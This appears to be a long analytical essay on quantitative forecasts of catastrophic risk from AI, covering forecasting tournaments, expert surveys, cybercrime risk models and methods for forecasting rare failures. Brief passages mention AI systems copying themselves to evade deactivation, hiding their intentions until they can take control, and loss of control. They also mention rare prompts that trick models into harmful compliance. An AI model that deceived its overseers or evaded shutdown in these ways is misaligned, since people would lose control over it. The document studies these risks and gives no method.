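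One forecasting question was whether, by 2030, an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The skeptics gave this a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent, they would have to lower that estimate to about 0.09% if it didn't happen. On average, they should expect their estimate to move by less than 0.02 percentage points, so the question looks almost worthless as a way to reach agreement. It is much more useful as a warning, because a "yes" would multiply even the skeptics' estimate by ten.

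## What surveys and tournaments say about catastrophic risk, including from AI

The dispute between the worried group and the skeptics grew out of an earlier and larger project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it to collect probabilities for catastrophes that have never happened and to see whether people who disagreed could change each other's minds. The institute has since scored some of the short-term forecasts, and researchers have surveyed hundreds more experts about AI.

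### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. They made their first forecasts alone. They then worked in a team of only experts or only superforecasters, joined a team that mixed the two, and finally read another team's arguments.

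A tournament held in 2022 can't reward people for accurate forecasts about 2100. Hadshar explains that for dates after 2030, the institute instead used "reciprocal scoring", an intersubjective measure that gave the highest scores to those who best predicted the other experts' and superforecasters' answers. It isn't a proper scoring rule for people's own beliefs. The institute also gave prizes for good written arguments.

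A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the overall medians, and Hadshar breaks them down by cause:

| Median chance by 2100 | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
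|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters also gave a 1% chance of catastrophe from natural pathogens, 0.8% from engineered ones and 0.05% from other natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes.

The figure for natural pathogens is the easiest to compare with history. Extending Cirillo and Taleb's fitted tail to 800 million deaths, a tenth of humanity, gives a 1% to 6% chance by 2100, depending on the year in which the count of epidemics starts. The superforecasters' estimate is at the bottom of that range. A likely reason, given in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, is that most forecasters lowered the base rate because of modern medicine.

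The superforecasters' medians for separate causes of catastrophe add up to about 8%, close to their 9% for any cause. For extinction, the separate causes add up to 0.47%, less than half of the 1% for any cause. This gap could arise because medians don't have to add up to the total and the list of causes is incomplete. But support theory predicts the opposite error, with the parts adding up to more than the whole, so some people may have picked 1% as a small round number.

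Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pathogens, so part of the disagreement may have been about how fragile the world is. The teams' main arguments for low estimates of AI risk were that killing everyone would be very hard to organize, that millions of people live in remote places and that humans would defend themselves. The arguments for high estimates were that an AI could use many means, including bioweapons and attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once.

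The experts were not a random sample of their fields. The 3% chance of extinction from AI is the median forecast of 29 people. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Experts who spend four months debating human extinction may be more worried about it than those who don't.

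People who did well at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of risk. AI experts in the top fifth gave a median 0.24% chance of extinction from AI, but there were only five of them. The superforecasters did better than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they had been talking to for years. These results are weak evidence that the lower estimates are right.

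Few participants changed their minds. To explain this, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025) suggest that people look for evidence that supports their views when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. They found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. This pattern fits their explanation, but these participants may also sincerely believe that the danger will come late.

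Despite the gap in probabilities, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks. Someone can think a risk is small and still think the world spends too little on it.

### What the first 38 answers showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four were about AI. Three of these concerned scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how much probability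 each group gave to the progress that occurred:

| AI progress | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. If these were four independent yes/no forecasts, multiplying the probabilities would make the outcomes about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But the rapid improvement of language models explains much of all four results. Counted as a single surprise, the results favor the experts by a factor of only two to four.

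On climate technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million. The experts also expected faster change than the superforecasters in AI, where it made their forecasts more accurate.

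Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have slightly beaten the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm. The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. An algorithm that always predicts no change would also predict no catastrophe every year until one happened, so its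 success on these questions is no reason to trust its forecasts of catastrophes.

The Forecasting Research Institute then compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the scores so far give no reason to prefer the experts' 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%, or the reverse. The tournament therefore doesn't support dismissing the worried experts because superforecasters have better records, or dismissing the superforecasters because they missed the progress in AI.

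Researchers have measured only whether people who are accurate on short-run questions tend to give high or low long-run estimates. Those people could lean one way and still be wrong. The result therefore does not show that short-run skill is useless for long-run forecasts. Researchers can test that only once they know how the long-run questions turned out.

Skill and long-run views could also be modestly correlated without it showing clearly in the data. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3, but luck accounts for three-quarters of the variation in scores on 38 questions. The expected correlation in the data is then 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, which is barely distinguishable from zero in a sample of 150 people. More questions resolve in 2030, which should reduce the noise.

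The superforecasters' mistake about AI progress does matter in another way, because their extinction forecasts depend partly on whether they expect advanced AI. After the tournament, the institute asked what the chance of extinction by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence, AI that can cheaply replace human labor, arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. A superforecaster who now considers such AI much more likely should therefore move towards 1%. But even if the superforecasters were certain that it would arrive by 2070, their median would be only a sixth of the experts', so different expectations about the speed of progress explain only part of the gap.

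*The Extinction Tournament* points out that survival to 2100 would provide little evidence about whether 3% or 0.4% was right. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would end up favoring the lower figure by 50.7% to 49.3%.

### Eight weeks of argument

Several participants blamed the tournament's format for the lack of agreement. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies from teammates who mostly used anonymous usernames, and another had wanted calls instead of written comments. The institute gave people better conditions in its later project with the worried group and the skeptics, who read, wrote and talked by video over eight weeks in April and May 2023. All 11 members of the worried group were experts, and nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

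A worried group and a skeptical group estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their views.

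Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, because each side could summarize the other's arguments well. The size of the gap explains some of it, because few arguments about the future are strong enough to move someone from 0.1% to 20%. By Bayes' rule, that takes evidence about 250 times as likely if the worried group is right as if it is wrong.

The two groups agreed on more than you would expect from their headline numbers. Both thought that AI better than humans at over 95% of economically important mental tasks would probably exist by 2100 (88% for the worried group and 90% for the skeptics). They also gave similar chances, 40% and 30% respectively, that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, a broader category that included large falls in population or well-being. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was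 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that more intelligent species, especially humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, and was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

Readers of the institute's summary debated whether that was a fault. One argued that people who predict a break with the past have to rely on theory, since past trends count against them. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument that doesn't persuade people with good forecasting records probably isn't good enough. That rule is reasonable for most subjects but less convincing for AI, where superforecasters as a group in 2022 gave a 2.3% chance to an AI winning Olympiad gold, which happened less than three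 years later.

### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now repeatedly surveys a larger group, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which started in 2025. The panel includes 60 superforecasters, about 1,400 members of the public and more than 300 experts, among them leading computer scientists, economists, AI company employees and policy specialists. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of the ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and included questions about disasters.

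One question was whether AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. Forecasters most often mentioned cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure as causes, followed by military systems.

The two thresholds in that definition are very different in size. Even at $10 million per life, 50 deaths are worth $500 million, or 1/200 of the financial threshold. A train crash or a serious accident at a chemical plant could meet the death threshold, so the 62% is mostly a forecast about accidents of a familiar size.

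The panel also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe on the tournament's scale, with more than 10% of humanity dead within five years. Experts answered for a world of slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and for one of rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks:

| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
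|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. Some doubted that a catastrophe would ever reach the threshold, because they expected smaller disasters to persuade governments to act first.

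These answers are fairly consistent. Under rapid progress, the median chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. Under slow progress, experts attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. If AI's 2% is 30% of the total, the total is just under 7%, and other causes again account for about 5%. The risk from asteroids or ordinary nuclear war should hardly depend on how fast AI improves. Some panelists disagreed, arguing that AI will soon play a part in every route to disaster.

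The panel also considered political effects. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

### A 23% that wasn't a probability

To get a single figure for AI catastrophe from this panel, one has to know how likely each speed of progress is. For the panel's first report, in 2025, experts estimated what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of the previous years. The report described the average expert's answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress by 2030, which is a different quantity.

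The difference sounds trivial, but titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows that it isn't. (titotal is a pseudonymous blogger, who credits another forum member, Yarrow Bouchard, with spotting the problem.) Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. Her average forecast of the share is

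0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%

That is her best answer because the institute scores squared errors. If it scored absolute errors, her best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two shares. Both answers differ from the 23% she believes.

Probably few respondents did this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster admitted answering as though it had asked for the probability of rapid progress. Nobody can tell how many others did the same, so we can't determine what the experts believed by correcting the report.

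The institute corrected it. Its researchers defended the original question, saying they could score it in 2030, whereas people might still disagree then about whether progress had been rapid. titotal suggested asking both questions, which would give researchers respondents' beliefs and a way to check them. Bouchard also objected that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress, which could have pulled answers upwards.

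Ezra Karger told titotal that the error had no large effect on the report's findings. That appears to be right for the risk of catastrophe. The ninth wave's figures for this risk are 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. If we assume 5% for the scenario in between, and treat the published shares of 28%, 49% and 23% as the probabilities of slow, intermediate and rapid progress, the overall risk by 2100 is 5.3%. If the true chance of rapid progress were only 10%, and slow progress were more likely by the same amount, it would be 4.3%.

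### Eighteen risks of at least 10%

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher numbers for a much shorter period. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts took part in up to three rounds covering 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to weapons and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

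For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, meant for example more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as the global collapse of democracy. Assuming governments and companies made no extra effort, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average chance of at least 10% of reaching that level. They gave the highest averages to dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design (21.5%), and to weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). Assuming "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks, they still put five above 10% and all 24 at 5% or more.

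The chance that at least one of 18 risks of 10% each happens depends on how they overlap. It is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, if they are independent, and 10% if they all happen together or not at all.

| How the 18 risks are related | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Average number of risks that turn catastrophic, if any do |
|---|---|---|
| All or none | 10% | 18 |
| Six independent groups of three, all or none within each group | 47% | 3.8 |
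| All independent | 85% | 2.1 |

In every row, the expected number is 18 × 0.1 = 1.8, because overlap doesn't affect an expected count. The panel's averages therefore imply an expected total of nearly two catastrophic outcomes in five years. That could mean that one or two are nearly certain, or that there is a small chance of many at once. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer a high chance of at least one catastrophe, because they didn't ask the panel for that probability and the risks are probably correlated. The categories also overlap by design. A bioweapon built with AI could count under both of the top two risks, so one disaster may count as several of the 18 outcomes.

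The chance of at least one catastrophe should be no less than 21.5%, the chance of the largest single risk, however much the risks overlap. The ninth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel suggests a lower figure. Its experts gave a 62% chance of an AI-caused event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and put a quarter of that chance before 2031, which makes about 16%. (The institute's wording could also mean a 25% chance before 2031.) An event that kills a million people also kills 50, so the larger disaster should be less likely. Yet the Delphi panel gave a single category of risk a higher chance of catastrophe than the 16% the institute's panel gave for an AI disaster of even the smaller size.

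Differences in the questions may explain much of this. The Delphi study included intangible harms, which the other survey left out. It also asked about levels of harm, not single events, so some experts may have added up losses over five years. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Five years at that rate would total nearly $105 billion, and if AI were behind most of it, the combined losses from fraud would count as catastrophic even if no single disaster occurred.

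The method could also raise the estimates. Someone with no opinion who spread 100 points evenly over five levels would give 20% to catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very worried people can pull far above the median. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, and each expert rated only risks in their own field, where they may be most concerned. The researchers acknowledge that experts who volunteer may be more worried than those who don't, and that forecasters with a track record might be better calibrated.

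The ranking of risks is probably more reliable than the percentages, as it was for illnesses in Fischhoff and MacGregor's experiment. But the confidence intervals for the top few risks overlap, so their exact order is uncertain.

### Comparing the numbers

Headlines could quote any of these figures as "the risk from AI":

| Source | Event caused by AI | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% experts, 0.38% superforecasters |
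| Tournament, 2022 | More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | 2100 | 12% experts, 2.13% superforecasters |
| Eight-week project, 2023 | Extinction or permanent collapse | 2100 | 20% worried group, 0.12% skeptics |
| Expert panel, 2026 | More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | 2100 | 10% with rapid progress, 2% with slow |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% experts, 70% superforecasters |
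| Delphi study, 2026 | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm | 2030 | 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks |

The two estimates of the chance that a tenth of humanity will die allow the fairest comparison because they use the same threshold and date. The tournament's AI experts gave 12% without assuming any particular speed of progress. The 2026 panel's median expert gave only 10%, even assuming rapid progress. AI improved faster between the two surveys than either group in the tournament had expected, which should have raised the estimates. The most likely reason for the lower figure is that the institute chose a broader range of experts. Readers can't detect this effect when a report attributes an estimate only to "experts".

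The worried group and the skeptics differ by a factor of about 170 on existential catastrophe. When the institute asked them about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, their medians were 32% and 1%, a factor of 32. Part of their disagreement is therefore about whether a disaster that killed most people would also kill the rest. The format of the question can also affect estimates, as it did when members of the public gave odds instead of percentages.

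Small details of wording will also decide which forecasts turn out to be right. In the ninth wave, experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

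If deaths from AI disasters followed a power law, the panel's answers would imply a much fatter tail than those estimated for wars or epidemics. Suppose that the 62% by 2050 referred only to events with at least 50 deaths. For the chance of at least 800 million deaths to be between 1% and 5%, the tail exponent would have to be about 0.2 or 0.3, compared with estimates of 0.53 for wars and 0.62 and 0.71 for epidemics. With an exponent of 0.6, the chance of at least 800 million deaths by 2050 would be about 1 in 20,000. The experts' answers are consistent if they think the worst AI catastrophes would have causes that don't also produce many smaller disasters, such as a system that hides its intentions until it can take control. Otherwise, they are giving the largest catastrophes too much probability or the smaller ones too little.

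## Risk models and scenarios for AI catastrophes

An expert can give a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe without explaining how it would happen, but researchers who build risk models have to divide the path to harm into steps and put a number on each one. The most detailed attempt so far is about cybercrime, where researchers at least have records of past crimes to start from.

### From test scores to yearly losses

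Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a method in six steps:

1. **Choose scenarios.** Combine a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. Their lists give 560 combinations for cybercrime, so they keep a few that are common, realistic and likely to change with AI.
2. **Break each scenario into four factors.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The chance of success is itself a product of steps, as in a fault tree.
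3. **Estimate every factor for a world without AI**, using crime statistics and past cases.
4. **Choose benchmarks**, standardized sets of tasks that measure what an AI system can do.
5. **Ask experts how AI would change each factor.** They take one benchmark task at a time and suppose that it is the hardest an AI can reliably solve.
6. **Simulate.** Draw a value for each factor from the experts' ranges, multiply the values, and repeat many times to get a distribution of expected yearly harm.

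Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals need to enter a network (a 40% chance), spread through it (50%) and lock its files (20%). Their overall chance of success is 4%. If AI raises the chance of entering to 48% and the chance of locking the files to 25%, the overall chance rises to 6%.

| | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 25 | × 1.25 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 70 | × 1.4 |
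| Chance of success | 4% | 6% | × 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | × 1.2 |
| Expected yearly loss | $20 million | $63 million | × 3.15 |

Each factor rises by at most half, but the expected loss more than triples. A test of whether AI helps criminals break in would miss most of that increase.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It used two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to find.

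### One model's results

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine models, in which organized criminals attack small companies with ransomware. The criminals steal a company's files, lock the originals and demand payment. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The model had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give up to 50 estimates. Each estimate needed a range, and the experts had to revise their estimates after a discussion.

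The experts expected AI to increase losses, and to increase them more as it solved harder tasks. But their estimates were so skewed that more than three-quarters of the simulations gave a smaller increase than the average, which is the headline figure. A few high estimates can raise the average this much. For example, if eight experts say that losses will double and a ninth says they will rise fiftyfold, the average is about a sevenfold increase.

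The experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about the chances of success. Disagreement about those quantities also grew as the benchmark task got harder. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no upper limit.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they should if they suspect they might be wrong. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with an average of 0.38. A high correlation would show that an expert allows for disagreement, but not that the expert is calibrated, because all nine could be wrong together.

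The simulated ranges also leave out how much damage could vary from one attack to another, because experts gave ranges only for average damage. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this probably underestimates risk when losses have a fat tail, and recommend modeling the tail separately. If one successful attack in 10,000 in the invented example cost $5 billion, that alone would add $500,000 to the average damage, doubling it. With 40 successful attacks a year, there is a 96% chance that ten years of records would contain no such loss, so experts who rely on those records would leave it out.

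### Language models in place of experts

A single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary cybersecurity specialists. They also had it estimate the ransomware model, to compare its answers with those of the human experts.

The human experts and the language model gave similar estimates of the chances of success, differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The model's estimates for attackers, attempts and damage were up to 70% lower. Because these factors are multiplied together, three that are each 54% lower make the total about ten times lower. In some cases, the human estimates of the increase in risk were more than ten times the model's. Nobody knows which estimates are closer to the truth. The nine human experts were volunteers, and the five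 simulated experts may have agreed mainly because one system produced them all.

Some of the language model's answers were clearly faulty. It sometimes gave a lower risk estimate for a more capable AI, although that AI could by definition do everything the weaker one could. In two of the nine risk models, AI at the level of late 2025 seemed to reduce expected losses. The language model's stated reason was that AI tools might slow or mislead skilled attackers, which is possible. But Murray and colleagues found that it had also replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones.

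That replacement can reverse a result. Suppose nine attacks in ten cost $1 million and the tenth costs $50 million, for an average of $5.9 million. An estimator thinks AI will make a typical attack 20% more costly and gives a symmetric range around $1.2 million. This estimate raises the typical damage but lowers the average by about 80%. This may be the most serious objection to using language models as experts on catastrophes, because the average damage from catastrophes depends on the rare large case.

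Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, but they describe ways to test the method. One of their models implies that each ransomware group will launch many more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and security companies should be able to see that increase in their data. Defenders and other AI systems would be changing at the same time, which would confound the test. But if the model implied a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses stayed flat, some part of the model would have to be wrong.

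### Imagining events before pricing them

Murray and colleagues deliberately chose kinds of attack that already happen. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider the harms that this selection omits. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have occurred, those that people have imagined but that have not occurred, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts can assign probabilities only to the first two.

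They propose to move events out of the unimagined category by repeating a procedure. One team writes detailed accounts of catastrophes, including what causes them and what might limit the damage. Insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers combine the results, and the writers start again. Carpenter and colleagues argue for keeping the writers and underwriters apart. The experiments on scenarios support this, since people who fill in the details of a story tend to overestimate its probability.

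The mathematics starts from a standard insurance model called a compound Poisson process. If N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t and Zᵢ is the loss from the i-th, the total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Events arrive independently at a constant average rate, so the expected loss per year is that rate times the average loss. Carpenter and colleagues compare an estimate based only on events that have occurred with one that also includes imagined events, which they call the process knowable risk estimator. An invented example shows the difference:

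| Kind of event | Average number per year | Loss from each | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has occurred | 2 | $50 million | $100 million |
| Imagined, first scenario | 0.01 | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Imagined, second scenario | 0.001 | $200 billion | $200 million |
| Unimagined | 0.001 | $300 billion | $300 million |

The true expected loss is $700 million a year. An estimate based only on historical losses is $100 million, and adding the imagined events raises it to $400 million. Ten more years of data would probably not reveal the underestimate, because there is an 89% chance that none of the three large events happens in that time.

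Carpenter and colleagues show in a mathematical model that, under assumptions about the cost of writing and evaluating scenarios, their process gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than history alone. This result applies to real catastrophes only if underwriters can judge the probabilities reasonably well. If the underwriters in the example gave the second scenario a 1% yearly chance instead of 0.1%, the estimate would rise to $2.2 billion, which is further from the true value than the historical figure.

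The simplest version of the model also uses an exponential loss distribution, which has a thin tail. If real losses have a fat tail, the model will underestimate the largest losses.

The closest existing practice that Carpenter and colleagues describe comes from terrorism insurance. American officials give insurers a hypothetical attack and ask what it would cost them. One example was a car bomb that scatters radioactive cesium in central Atlanta, with the street corner, bomb size and wind direction specified. The exercise shows that insurers can estimate the losses from an event they have never seen. But it doesn't test the harder half of the proposal, which is estimating the chance of such an event, because the officials asked only for the losses.

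### Extrapolating from the worst test results

For some AI failures, researchers can collect thousands of observations before release. A company might test a chatbot on a million prompts, then release it to people who send it ten billion. If one prompt in a hundred million makes it comply with a dangerous request, the test has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, but users will send about a hundred after release.

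In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues proposed a forecast that doesn't require observing any failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain how it works. The tester measures how close each prompt comes to causing a failure, for example by calculating the probability p that the response is harmful. The tester then converts p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and looks only at the highest scores. In many cases these lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity:

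ln(share of prompts scoring above s) ≈ as + b

Extending the line gives the score that one prompt in a million should exceed. This extrapolation assumes that the scores have an exponential tail (ξ = 0 in extreme value theory).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the line gives one prompt in 100 a 0.1% chance or more of a harmful response, and one in 1,000 a chance of at least 1%. Each further tenfold increase in rarity then divides −ln p by 1.5:

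| Rarity of the prompt | Forecast chance of a harmful response |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 13% |
| 1 in a million | 26% |

No prompt the tester has seen produces a harmful response much more than 1% of the time, but the tester can forecast that the worst prompt in a million will produce one about a quarter of the time.

Schwarzer and Niekum identify three sources of error. The first is chance, since the forecast depends on a few top scores. When it uses the ten highest scores, the usual way of estimating their rarity makes forecasts too high on average. The second is curvature in the tail of the scores. The forecast is too low if the tail is fatter than exponential and too high if it is thinner. The third is a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks, which makes the forecast too low.

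The most harmful prompts can be too rare to appear in a test. Suppose that one prompt in 100,000 uses a trick that produces a harmful response 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing the trick, but a million users' prompts will almost certainly include it. A curve fitted to the ordinary prompts in the test would still give a forecast of 26% for the worst of those million, instead of 90%. Fitting a better curve wouldn't help, because the ordinary prompts contain no information about the trick.

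When Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts that had been marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. The failure being forecast was mild, a response that began with an offensive word. In one illustration, with 250 test prompts and 2,050 later ones, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude). They chose this example to show a large error, but eight of the 40 sets of prompts had worse underpredictions. Testing eleven models on the same type of prompt also provides much less evidence than testing eleven separate kinds of failure would. Still, the results show that the method can underestimate risk on ordinary data, even when forecasting to less than ten times the size of the test.

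They change the AI system to make it easier to forecast, instead of changing the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small group that represents a test and a large group that represents real use. They forecast the worst scores in the large group from the small one, then adjust the system to reduce the forecast error. This could make the system more predictable by making it worse, so they allow a change to a score only if it lowers the risk.

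In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, the new training method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, while training the model only to be safer cut it by a factor of less than six. In a simulated grid with rare traps, the new method cut the error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training to perform well. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the new method typically cut the error by a factor of about three.

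Developers can retrain an AI system to fit a forecast, which is impossible with hurricanes. But the training can presumably make the tail fit the forecast only for the kinds of prompt in the training set. If users invent a new trick after release, the forecast may again be too low. Even a perfect forecast of how often a system misbehaves would not measure how much harm follows.

### Putting a price on loss of control

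Analysts have even less to count when they turn to loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, compared 12 such scenarios from earlier writing, using economic impact as a stand-in for both how severe and how lasting each would be. They sorted the results into three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm but falls short of the economic threshold that American officials use for national-level events.
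- **Bounded loss of control** does great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

Measuring losses in dollars makes it possible to compare different scenarios, but it leaves out information such as how long the harm lasts. An AI failure that costs $10 billion in a day counts the same as one that costs $10 billion over a year.

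The measure also stops being useful for the largest catastrophes. At $10 million per life, a typical figure in American cost-benefit analysis, the death of 8 billion people comes to $80 quadrillion, roughly 700 times the world's yearly output. No one could pay such a sum or insure against the loss. Multiplying it by a yearly chance of one in a million gives an expected loss of $80 billion a year, while a chance of one in a billion gives $80 million. The result depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can check, which is the practical form of the problem Weitzman and Nordhaus argued about.

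Stix and colleagues give no probabilities for the scenarios, but they argue that society is very likely to face a loss-of-control threat eventually, because even well-designed systems will sometimes malfunction. Like the American warnings that a pandemic would come sooner or later, this claim is almost impossible to disprove, and it doesn't give a government the annual probability it needs to decide what to do now. Their advice, such as giving AI systems only the permissions they need for a task, is easy enough to follow that it is sensible across a wide range of risk levels.

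### Scenarios with dates

Much AI forecasting is about when AI will reach certain abilities, since most catastrophe scenarios depend on that. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed these forecasts for the research organization RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They found that the field has no resolved forecasts for measuring calibration. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

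Estimates of AI timelines are unsettled. In the largest survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey only a year before. The median date for the full automation of labor, which sounds like a similar event, was 69 years later, in 2116.

Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and Sarma and colleagues argue that this agreement makes the shift more credible. That would be true if the methods were independent, but their users follow the same news about AI, so one surprise can move all three.

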